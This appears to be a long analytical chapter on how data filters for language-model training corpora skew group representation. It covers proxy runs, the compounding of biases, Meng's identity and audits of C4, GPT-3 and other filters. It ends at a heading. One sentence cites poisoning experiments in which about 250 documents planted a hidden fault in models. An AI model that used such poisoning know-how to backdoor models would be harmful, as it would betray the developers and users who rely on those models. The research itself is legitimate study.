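Training a full-sized model for every candidate filter would cost too much, so teams use proxy runs, in which they train small models on each candidate corpus and assume that the corpus that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora and repeating the runs with different random starting points.

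Comparing the models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions would be wrong. Many of those errors may involve corpora of nearly equal quality, since scores varied between runs on the same corpus with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. Some corpora also seemed to overtake others as models grew. The researchers tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none made better use of computing power than comparing models of one size.

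Reliability depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models could predict results on ARC-Easy, while HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, needed much larger ones. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost unpredictable. Small models often fail coding tests completely, so comparing their scores is uninformative. Magnusson and colleagues found that measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer raised the accuracy of predictions for two coding tests from near chance to about 80%, but did not improve predictions for two mathematics tests.

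The training settings can also change which dataset does better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM with a version filtered more strictly for repetitive text. DCLM did better at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far a model's parameters move at each step, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate.

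A simplified version of their explanation considers a single training step with learning rate η. The change in test loss is approximately

−ηg + ½η²h

where g measures how well the step points towards lower test loss, and h measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose corpus A has g = 1 and h = 4, while corpus B has g = 0.9 and h = 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by about 0.0090, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.080 and B by 0.085, so the order is reversed.

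Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models at learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They checked the small models' ranking of 23 corpora against the ranking from larger models, whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at the lower rates.

These results support proxy runs only over a limited range of model sizes. The largest models in both studies had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on models whose training compute differed by a factor of 175, but that predictions could fail when the proxy was much smaller than the target. A small proxy run would miss a reversal like the one in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, where unfiltered text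 became the better choice as models grew.

Bias in the evaluation text also biases the results of a proxy run. Wang and colleagues explain that at very low learning rates, the ranking of corpora mostly depends on how similar each one is to the evaluation text. If that text contains no dialect or hobby writing, a corpus that has lost both will rank at least as high as one that has kept them, and using larger proxy models will not correct the mistake.

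## Why a small bias in a filter matters more at scale

A filter that does well on its tests may still remove one kind of document slightly more often than another. The resulting skew does not depend on how many documents the filter processes, but large corpora usually go through more filters, with stricter thresholds, and both can increase the skew. The random error that might hide a skew in a small corpus is also almost zero in a large one.

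### How unequal removal changes a group's share

Suppose a filter removes a share a of the documents in one group and a share b of all the others. If the corpus starts with G documents from the group and H others, (1 − a)G and (1 − b)H remain. The group's odds, meaning the number of its documents divided by the number of others, become

new odds = old odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If a group makes up half the corpus, the odds that a document belongs to it are 1 before filtering. If the filter removes 10% of the group and 5% of the rest, the odds fall to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and the group's share falls to 0.947/1.947, or 48.6%.

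The formula uses the shares that remain after filtering, so the same gap between removal rates reduces the group's share more when the filter removes more. Removing 95% of the group's text and 90% of the rest is also a five-point gap, but it halves the group's odds and reduces a starting share of one half to one third.

A fall from 50% to 48.6% is hard to detect in a small corpus. If 1,000 documents remain, the standard error of the share is about 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1.4-point shift the filter caused. If a million remain, the standard error is 0.05 points and the shift is 27 times as large. The bias is the same in both cases, but it makes up nearly all of the error in the larger corpus.

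When numbers are small, chance can also look like bias or hide it. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, calculated the odds for an employer who uses a test to choose 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom are from a minority. Even if the two groups have the same average ability on the test, there is a 24% chance that the minority's selection rate will be less than 80% of the majority's. If the minority's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, there is still a 27.5% chance that its selection rate will equal or exceed the majority's. Chance can distort the results of keeping 30 documents out of 300 in the same way, but it would have almost no effect when keeping 30 million out of 300 million.

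At larger scales, a few classifiers also replace many human reviewers, whose personal habits partly cancel out. Adding more classifiers may not help much if their biases are correlated. Using a mathematical model of judging panels, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds that k judges whose biases have a correlation of c reduce bias only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges are only as effective as 1.1 independent ones. Several classifiers trained on one large model's grades could easily be that similar, though their actual correlation would have to be measured.

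### Several filters in a row

Each filter again multiplies the odds that a remaining document belongs to the group. Suppose the group starts as half the corpus, and each of five filters removes 10% of the group's remaining documents and 5% of the others. Each filter then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.947⁵, or 0.763. The group has lost 41% of its documents, while the rest of the corpus has lost 23%, and the group now makes up 43.3% of what remains.

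A small bias could enter a real pipeline at many steps. Besides the usual checks on length, symbols and repetition, the pipeline in *Olmo 3* drops any page with fewer than five sentences. People who post short, informal messages might lose a few more documents than others at several of these steps.

Some teams also apply several thresholds in one step. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a web corpus in which each document gets separate scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Removing every document that fell below the threshold on any score reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. If the four thresholds were independent and equally strict, each would remove about 9% of documents. A group of documents that failed each threshold 12% of the time would then be about 12% less likely than average to remain in the corpus.

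To multiply the effects correctly, a team has to use each filter's removal rates for the documents that reach it. If two filters target the same documents, the second finds few left and adds little skew. *Dolma* compared the documents its web filters flagged in samples of 20 to 43 million documents and found generally low overlap. This means the filters' biases can compound, but it does not show that the filters disproportionately remove documents from the same groups.

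Filters that lean in opposite directions cancel out. If a second filter removed 5% of the group and 10% of the rest, it would restore the group's share to exactly half. Research on promotions gives another reason for caution. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) repeated a well-known simulation in which a small bias in performance ratings left few women at the top of a company. They found that the result required a constant bias and decades of promotion cycles. A corpus goes through far fewer rounds of filtering, so five equal steps in the same direction are closer to a bad case than a typical one, but they are plausible if the people who built the filters had similar ideas of good writing.

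### How a strict threshold amplifies a small gap

A single filter can cause a large skew if it keeps only the highest scores. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread but slightly different averages. The table shows the lower-scoring group's retention rate as a percentage of the other group's, with the gap between the averages measured in standard deviations.

| Share of the other group kept | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
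|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| 50% | 92% | 84% | 62% |
| 10% | 84% | 69% | 37% |
| 1% | 76% | 58% | 24% |

Most people comparing a few documents from each group would not notice a gap of 0.2. If the groups are the same size, then near the middle of the scale there are about 98 documents from the lower group for every 100 from the other. But a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from its middle, so at the score that only one document in a hundred exceeds, there are about 62 for every 100. Some real pipelines keep about 2% of a crawl, and if they made that cut using a single score, the retention figure for a gap of 0.2 would be 61%.

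Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, studied this effect in public services that ration help by ranking people. They showed that for high thresholds, the ratio between two groups' selection rates grows roughly in proportion to

exp(t × q × d)

where t is the threshold in standard deviations, d is the gap between the groups, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the score follows the underlying trait. A noisier score reduces the disparity. If q is 0.5, a true gap of 0.2 becomes a gap of 0.1 in the scores, and at the strictest threshold in the table the lower group's relative retention is 76% instead of 58%. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data, in risk scores for 583 families known to a Toronto child welfare agency, and in predictions for about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. When they added noise to the scores, the disparities became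 smaller. For a corpus, a noisier filter would be a poor remedy because it would also let in more rubbish.

The arithmetic is the same whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or a bias in the score, but a biased score makes the filter drop good documents from one group and keep worse ones from the other. In one of Arbuzov's examples, a biased test admits the top 10% of candidates, and those admitted from the disfavoured group have a 34% average chance of success, compared with 18% for those from the favoured group.

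Larger pools also encourage stricter selection. A team that wants 100 million documents can get them by keeping half of a pool of 200 million or 1% of a pool of 10 billion. Keeping 1% should give better text by the classifier's standard, but with a gap of 0.2 it reduces the lower-scoring group's relative retention from 84% to 58%.

These figures hold only if the two groups' scores are equally spread. Otherwise, a strict threshold favours the group with the wider spread, as *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows for two groups with the same average. A wider spread can also outweigh a lower average. If the lower-scoring group has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, perhaps because the classifier judges its writing less consistently, and the gap is still 0.2, its relative retention is 87% when the filter keeps half of the other group, but 176% when it keeps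 1%. A team therefore cannot predict the skew at a strict threshold from average scores alone.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an equation for the error in an average when some members of a population are more likely than others to be in the data. For a filter, the population is the crawl and the data are the documents it keeps. Let R be 1 for a document that the filter keeps and 0 for one it removes, and let G be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a document in dialect and 0 for any other. Then

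average of G in the data − average of G in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between R and G, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of G in the population. The difference on the left equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. Because R has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), that covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing it by f gives the right-hand side. The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any method of selection.

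In the first example above, the filter keeps 92.5% of the crawl, so the middle term is 0.285. The standard deviation for a share of one half is 0.5, and the correlation is −0.095. Multiplying the three gives −0.0135, the same fall of 1.35 percentage points that the odds formula gives.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation (2026)*, a review of survey methods, notes that an analyst can control only one of the three terms, ρ. A corpus team can also choose f. For a given correlation, the error is ten times as large when the team keeps 1% of the crawl as when it keeps half.

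Random sampling makes ρ very small, typically about 1/√N for a population of N, which is why the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. Nothing in a biased selection method makes ρ shrink as the population grows. If ρ stays the same, the error measured in standard errors of a random sample is ρ × √(N − 1), so it grows with the square root of the population even though the error in percentage points does not change.

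Another way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen documents that would give an equally accurate average:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Even if the crawl in the example had a billion documents, an estimate of the group's original share from the 925 million documents left after filtering would be no more accurate than one from about 1,370 documents drawn at random from the crawl.

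### Polls and vaccination surveys

Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. Meng compared a large survey with the results in each state and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting that choice in the survey. Meng then imagined combining all the late polls into one dataset covering 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, that dataset would have an effective sample size of about 400. An analyst who treated the responses as random would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic margin would be about 5 points.

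A correlation of −0.005 sounds negligible partly because so few people responded. In a tied race, it could arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. Those rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but one is nearly 10% lower than the other, so the odds formula gives Trump 47.5% of the responses instead of 50%. This is a moderate relative bias, and the very large sample size did not correct it.

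*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election using a survey of 60,000 people. For estimating Trump's vote share, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state, although the number of respondents ranged from 85 in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas. The survey reached a similar share of voters in each state, so the formula gave similar effective sample sizes. Errors grew roughly with the square root of the number of voters, as Meng's argument predicts for a constant correlation. The pattern was weaker among respondents whom public records confirmed as voters.

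*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) provides a second case, comparing two 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. One survey recruited about 25,000 people a week through Facebook, and the other interviewed about 2,700 a week by telephone. The Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points, and its median effective sample size was 2. The telephone survey overestimated it by an average of 14 points, with a median effective sample size of 9. Even after weighting, 74% of the Facebook respondents had at least a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults.

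The study followed earlier work on the American version of the Facebook survey, which had about 250,000 responses a week. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found that the survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the survey, agreed in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it was biased, but objected to judging it by that measure alone because it was designed to detect changes and compare places. They calculated that even on one of the survey's worst dates, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did.

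The Indian data support their point. When Yang and colleagues used the Facebook survey to estimate weekly changes in vaccination, its median effective sample size rose from 2 to about 1,900. The survey's bias was similar in consecutive weeks, so subtracting one week's figure from the next removed most of it.

### How far the identity applies to language models

Meng's identity applies directly to averages over a corpus, such as the share of documents in dialect, the mean document length or the frequency of a word. A trained model is not such an average. Meng describes finding similar measures for other kinds of estimate as an open problem, and Yang and colleagues also say the method works only for means.

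Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss over the corpus. For any fixed model, the identity gives the exact difference between its average loss on the filtered corpus and on the crawl. If the filter tends to remove documents that the model predicts badly, the loss on the filtered corpus will understate the loss on the crawl. But training changes the model, and the identity does not measure how different the finished model would have been if trained on another corpus.

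The effect probably depends on what someone asks the model to do. With no prompt, a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would write in dialect as often as the corpus does, so its output would have the same skew. If the prompt is already in dialect, the model mainly has to predict how dialect text continues. It might learn to do that well from a corpus with too little dialect, much as the Facebook survey measured weekly changes well despite getting the overall level wrong. But if the filter keeps only the dialect documents closest to standard English, what the model learns about dialect will be skewed too.

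The identity also measures error against the full crawl, but a corpus team doesn't want to reproduce the crawl, which is full of spam. A good filter should correlate strongly with quality. Correlation is a fault only for traits the team did not mean to select on, and someone has to decide which traits those are.

Given these limits, the surveys support the modest conclusion that more data from the same biased process does not correct the bias. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on what machine learning can infer from passively collected data, reaches a similar conclusion and cites Meng's finding that adding data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling. The surveys do not show how much a given skew harms a model.

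### More text from every group

A larger corpus can also reduce the harm, because it usually contains more text from every group. If a group makes up 1% of a crawl, an unbiased corpus of a million documents would have 10,000 from that group. If a team started with a billion documents and applied the five biased filters described above, the group's share would fall to about 0.77%, but 5.9 million of its documents would remain. A model that needs a certain amount of text to learn a dialect or a specialist subject would be much better off with the larger, more skewed corpus.

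In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of every size tested. This suggests that, for some kinds of learning, the number of examples can matter more than their share of the training data. But a hidden fault is much simpler to learn than a dialect, so the result may not apply to ordinary skills.

This advantage disappears if the team uses a larger crawl only to be more selective. In the earlier example, where the team wants 100 million documents, a group with 1% of the pool and a gap of 0.2 would have about 840,000 documents in the corpus if the pool held 200 million, but only about 580,000 if it held 10 billion.

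Neither loss is visible in the finished corpus alone. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about ρ, because everyone in it was included. Pollsters can't calculate ρ until after the election, but a corpus team can calculate it as soon as a filter has run, if the team kept the removed documents and can tell which group each one belongs to.

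## Measuring what a filter removes

To check whether a filter treats groups of documents differently, a team labels documents by a trait such as dialect, topic or region and compares the share of each group that the filter removes. Researchers have done this for several well-known filters since 2021 and found large differences. The group with the largest share removed varies by filter, and part of the difference comes from what the documents are about.

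### The audit procedure

The team has to keep the rejected documents, because the finished corpus doesn't include them. The team then labels a random sample of the rejected documents and a random sample of those that passed the filter.

Suppose a filter rejects 60 million documents from a crawl of 100 million and keeps the other 40 million. Readers label 1,000 documents from each pile and find dialect in 30 of the rejects and 10 of the kept documents. That implies about 1.8 million dialect documents among the rejects and 400,000 in the corpus, so the filter removed 1.8 of every 2.2 million, or 82%. In general,

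removal rate = R × r / (R × r + K × k)

where R and K are the numbers of documents rejected and kept, and r and k are the group's shares of the two samples. The same calculation for all other documents gives about 60%. The filter therefore kept 18% of dialect and 40% of everything else, which by the odds formula cuts dialect's odds by 55%. With samples this small, the removal rate for dialect could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%, but even the lower figure is well above 60%.

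Reading a random sample works poorly for rare groups. In C4, the older web corpus described earlier, the usual detector classifies fewer than one page in 800 as African American Language, so 1,000 random pages would contain about one. Auditors of large corpora therefore use labels that a program can assign to every document. Some run a dialect classifier or count keywords, as OpenAI did with its image data. Others use the publisher's location, what website owners write about themselves, or the names of well-known people in the text. These labels measure different things, since a dialect label describes how someone writes and a name shows only whom the page is about.

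Some teams check a filter by reading documents that score close to its threshold. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch training corpus, uses such documents to adjust the threshold for each source, and warns that a Dutch language filter may score dialects as "less Dutch". Borderline documents help in choosing a threshold, but they can't show what share of a group's documents the filter removes, because most of the removed documents may score far below the threshold.

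### C4's word blocklist

C4's blocklist began as a list of words that a search engine should not suggest to users. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of C4 that were identical except for the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 7.6%.

Every document was labelled using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to identify words typical of different groups. The blocklist removed 6.2% of documents in English associated with white Americans, 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, and 42% of those in African American Language. After filtering, African American Language made up 0.07% of the corpus.

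Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 sets of identity terms covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be rejected. When the team read 50 rejected documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The team also used a program to sort a sample of 100,000 rejected documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

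The dialect figures depend on labels that are often wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check 1,054 texts that the same model had picked from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the model had rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

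Such labelling errors can make a removal rate too low or too high. Suppose only 40% of the documents labelled as African American Language really are, and the blocklist removes the mislabelled ones at the ordinary rate of 6.2%. An overall rate of 42% would then mean that the list removes 96% of the genuine ones, so the errors hide most of the bias. But if the mislabelled documents are full of explicit song titles and the list removes 60% of them, it removes only 15% of the genuine ones, and the errors create much of the apparent bias. Checking labels by hand in both the removed and the kept documents would show which case is closer to the truth.

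Counting again with the same model tests the arithmetic but does not solve this problem. Deas and colleagues found 447,032 documents in African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, so the blocklist removed 37%. It also changed the mix of dialect features in the documents that remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards.

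### GPT-3's quality filter and school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied the classifier that OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3. OpenAI had not released it, so the researchers built a copy from the published description. The copy's F1 score on new text was 90.4%.

They ran the copy on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These articles belong to one genre, and a school's address links them to public data on its area. For 968 of the schools, the researchers used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average quality score:

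- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree in the ZIP code
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, and another of the same size is in an entirely urban county where 60% have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. The rural school's predicted score is about 11 points lower. But these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An address is also a crude label, because a ZIP code can contain both rich and poor schools.

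The study measured scores rather than removal rates. The number of articles removed would depend on how a developer used the scores, and a strict threshold could widen the gap.

To see whether higher scores reflected quality in some other sense, Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier with three outside standards. The classifier gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended much more on the essay question. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, it favoured non-fiction over poetry and plays. None of these standards perfectly measures how useful a text is for training, but the results make it hard to argue that the filter was simply detecting good writing.

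### Website authors and ten filters

Many websites have an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected these pages from 10.3 million sites, extracted the owners' occupations and locations, and paired each about page with another page from the same site. They then ran ten filters on the other page, not on the self-description.

The labels were fairly accurate. In hand checks, the program assigned 91% of sites to a valid country, and its F1 score for finding occupations and other social roles was 0.898. But the labels cover only owners who chose to mention these things.

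The filters included four quality classifiers with different reference sets, a perplexity filter, the Gopher rules on length and repetition, and four language identifiers. Because the filters use different scales, the researchers compared most of them by dropping roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. They applied the Gopher rules with the original limits, which removed about 28% of pages. The table gives the removal rates for some of the most affected occupations and roles.

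| Filter | All pages | Roles that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-3's classifier | 10% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | 10% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
| Classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites | 10% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| fastText language identifier | 10% | Lighting designers 19%, production designers 18% |
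| Gopher rules | 28% | Jewelry designers 42%, production designers 40% |

The designers' pages may have scored poorly because they were mostly pictures with short captions. The classifiers favored pages similar to those in their reference sets. For example, classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites and correspondents. People in more prestigious occupations also tended to score higher for quality, though the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23).

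Filters often removed pages from Asian sites at the highest rates. One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe.

Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals. Some personal pages still scored badly. In one group of sites, typified by the words "blog", "like" and "love", which would probably include the beekeeper's, the copy of GPT-3's classifier put 16% of pages in the lowest-scoring tenth and 16% in the highest. Removing only the lowest tenth would therefore reduce the group's share of the corpus, while keeping only the highest tenth would increase it, so an audit at one threshold does not show what the same filter would do at another.

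### Why the direction depends on the filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 web crawl. They used a program to find people's names, then looked the people up in Wikidata, a public database, to get their gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, 21.5% of which were of women. The study's "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

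| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
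| Quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The filters for harmful text generally removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, while both quality classifiers did the reverse. The quality classifiers also removed far more text. At these rates, the blocklist would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages would raise it to 24.7%. If a pipeline used both and they acted independently, the share would be about 24.4%. Someone who audited only the blocklist could therefore wrongly conclude that women's share of the finished corpus had fallen.

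A group's removal rate is an average over the kinds of text in which it appears:

group's removal rate = sum over kinds of text of (share of the group's text of that kind × removal rate for that kind)

A filter that doesn't use gender as a criterion can still remove more text about one gender if it targets a kind of text in which that gender is more common. The words that C4's blocklist matched most often included "sex", "porn" and "nude". Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in text flagged by the blocklists and toxicity classifiers, but it was not among their top five in the unfiltered text. Men's occupations were much the same in the flagged text as in the unfiltered text.

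The quality classifiers score text by how closely it resembles their reference sets, not by whether it is harmful. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The classifiers removed more mentions of men because men appeared more often on pages unlike the reference sets, but the results do not show which pages those were. Classifiers can also differ in how they treat dialect. Only three of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured African American Language, and two of those had Wikipedia in their reference sets.

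The names of notable people are a limited label. Wikidata lists more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners, and the method misses people without an entry. It also measures text about women, not text by women.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged, so they are not removal rates, and comparing them can mislead. For example, if the blocklist flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, its true rate is 1% for both. If other filters flag 100 additional sentences about the first group but only 20 about the second, the blocklist's share of flagged sentences is 50% for the first group and 83% for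 the second.

The same study gives better evidence that the filters flag harmless text. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. They agreed on 85% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the share of harmless text among everything the filters flag could be lower.

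### Separating content from identity

One objection to these audits is that groups differ in what they write. If a filter removes dialect pages more often because more of them are explicit song lyrics, it may be working as its makers intended. To test this, a team can compare removal rates within each topic, such as dialect lyrics with other lyrics and dialect news with other news.

The table shows two hypothetical filters that each remove 33% of dialect pages and 8.5% of other pages. Music makes up 80% of the dialect pages and 10% of the others, and the remaining pages in both groups are local news.

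| Filter and topic | Dialect pages removed | Other pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, music | 40% | 40% |
| Filter A, local news | 5% | 5% |
| Filter B, music | 35% | 13% |
| Filter B, local news | 25% | 8% |

Filter A removes a lot of text about music, but it removes dialect at the same rate as other text on the same topic. Filter B removes about three times as much dialect within each topic. Their overall removal rates are identical, so the difference shows only when texts are matched by topic.

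The most complete comparison of this kind, by Lucy and colleagues, used regression to account for a site's topic, region, page length and type of owner, and whether it came from one of five mainly English-speaking countries. Adding their coefficients gives the predicted difference between an Asian page and an otherwise similar American one. All four language identifiers still scored the Asian page lower, by 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations, and the perplexity filter scored it 0.15 lower. Three of the four quality classifiers scored the Asian page higher, by up to 0.16, and the fourth scored it only 0.04 lower. Topic therefore does not explain the language identifiers' lower scores for Asian pages, but it may explain much of any disadvantage for Asian sites under the quality classifiers.

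Even this comparison leaves some differences in content. The researchers read paragraphs that the identifiers had marked as not English. Some were mislabeled English paragraphs that contained foreign names of people, places or products. Others were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, on pages that used two languages. Whether to drop those pages depends on whether the developers want bilingual text.

The other audits did less to separate the two explanations. Gururangan and colleagues compared schools within one genre, but their regression on wealth and place left out topic, which they studied separately in 10,000 opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. These effects are larger than those of wealth, so if rural students write more about food and less about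 national politics, topic could explain part of the gap between schools.

Dodge and colleagues did not match documents on topic, but later figures allow a rough check. Deas and colleagues found that about 15% of the documents labelled as African American Language shared at least eight consecutive tokens with known hip-hop lyrics before the blocklist was applied, and about 12% did afterwards. The list must therefore have removed about 50% of the documents with such overlaps and 35% of those without. Lyrics explain some of the high removal rate, but not most of it. However, the song collection was incomplete, and the labels have the errors described above.

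Stranisci and Hardmeier compared occupations but did not calculate removal rates for men and women within each one, so their results cannot show whether the blocklist would treat a male and a female politician differently.

Matching tests whether a filter treats similar documents alike, but not whether the developers should accept the overall result. Filter A would still leave the corpus with much less dialect, so a model trained on it would have few examples of how dialect speakers write about music. Matching on very narrow topics can also hide a bias, because a topic defined by dialect words contains no documents without dialect for comparison.

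Another approach is to have people mark a sample of documents from each group as worth keeping or not, without seeing the filter's decisions, and then compare what share of the good documents the filter removed from each group. This accounts for real differences in quality as well as topic, provided the readers do not share the filter's bias.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit a filter only if they can run it or see what it rejected. The audit of C4 was possible because C4's developers had published their code. The school-newspaper study had to use a replica of GPT-3's classifier, which may differ from the original.

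Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see how developers filtered harmful text. They found that after a period of greater openness, recent reports disclosed less. Many gave only a general statement that the developers had removed unsafe or low-quality content, and most did not release the code. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe such filtering. The review names Dolma and RefinedWeb as exceptions. It covers few models released after 2024, and some later reports, such as *Olmo 3*, describe their filters in detail.

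Public evidence therefore comes largely from older or open filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still cites the school-newspaper and website studies for the claim that quality filters exclude communities. Newer classifiers could be better or worse, but figures from Deas and colleagues suggest that one of them has a strong effect. Documents labelled as African American Language made up about 0.03% of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which implies that the educational classifier kept them about a thirtieth as often as other pages. The labels are unreliable and the comparison does not account for topic, so this ratio cannot show how much of the loss is due to dialect.

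A developer could make such estimates unnecessary by publishing each filter's removal rates by group and the labelling method, without releasing any text. Stranisci and colleagues similarly recommend that developers document how often each word list flags text about different groups.

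## Testing whether the skew reaches the model

An audit can show that a filter removed more text about one group than another, but not whether a model trained on the remaining text behaves differently. The most direct test is to train two models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus, and compare their outputs. Both models need the same size, settings and number of training tokens, so that only the text differs.

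Suppose a filter has reduced women's share of the people in a corpus from 50% to 48.6%, as in the earlier example of unequal removal. A team trains a model on each version of the corpus, asks both models to write short stories about an unnamed person, and counts the stories about women. If each model wrote about women at exactly the rate they appear in its corpus, the team would need about 10,500 stories from each model to distinguish the difference from chance.

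Writing more stories does not remove chance from training. A number called a seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. Their scores differed by up to 3.94 percentage points on a test of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A gap of two or three points between a filtered and an unfiltered model could therefore be due to chance, and the team would have to repeat both runs with several seeds to find out.

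Repeated training runs are expensive, and many teams never check for this kind of skew. *Repetition over Diversity*, the study of German text, trained models on its filtered data but left tests for demographic bias to future work.

### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

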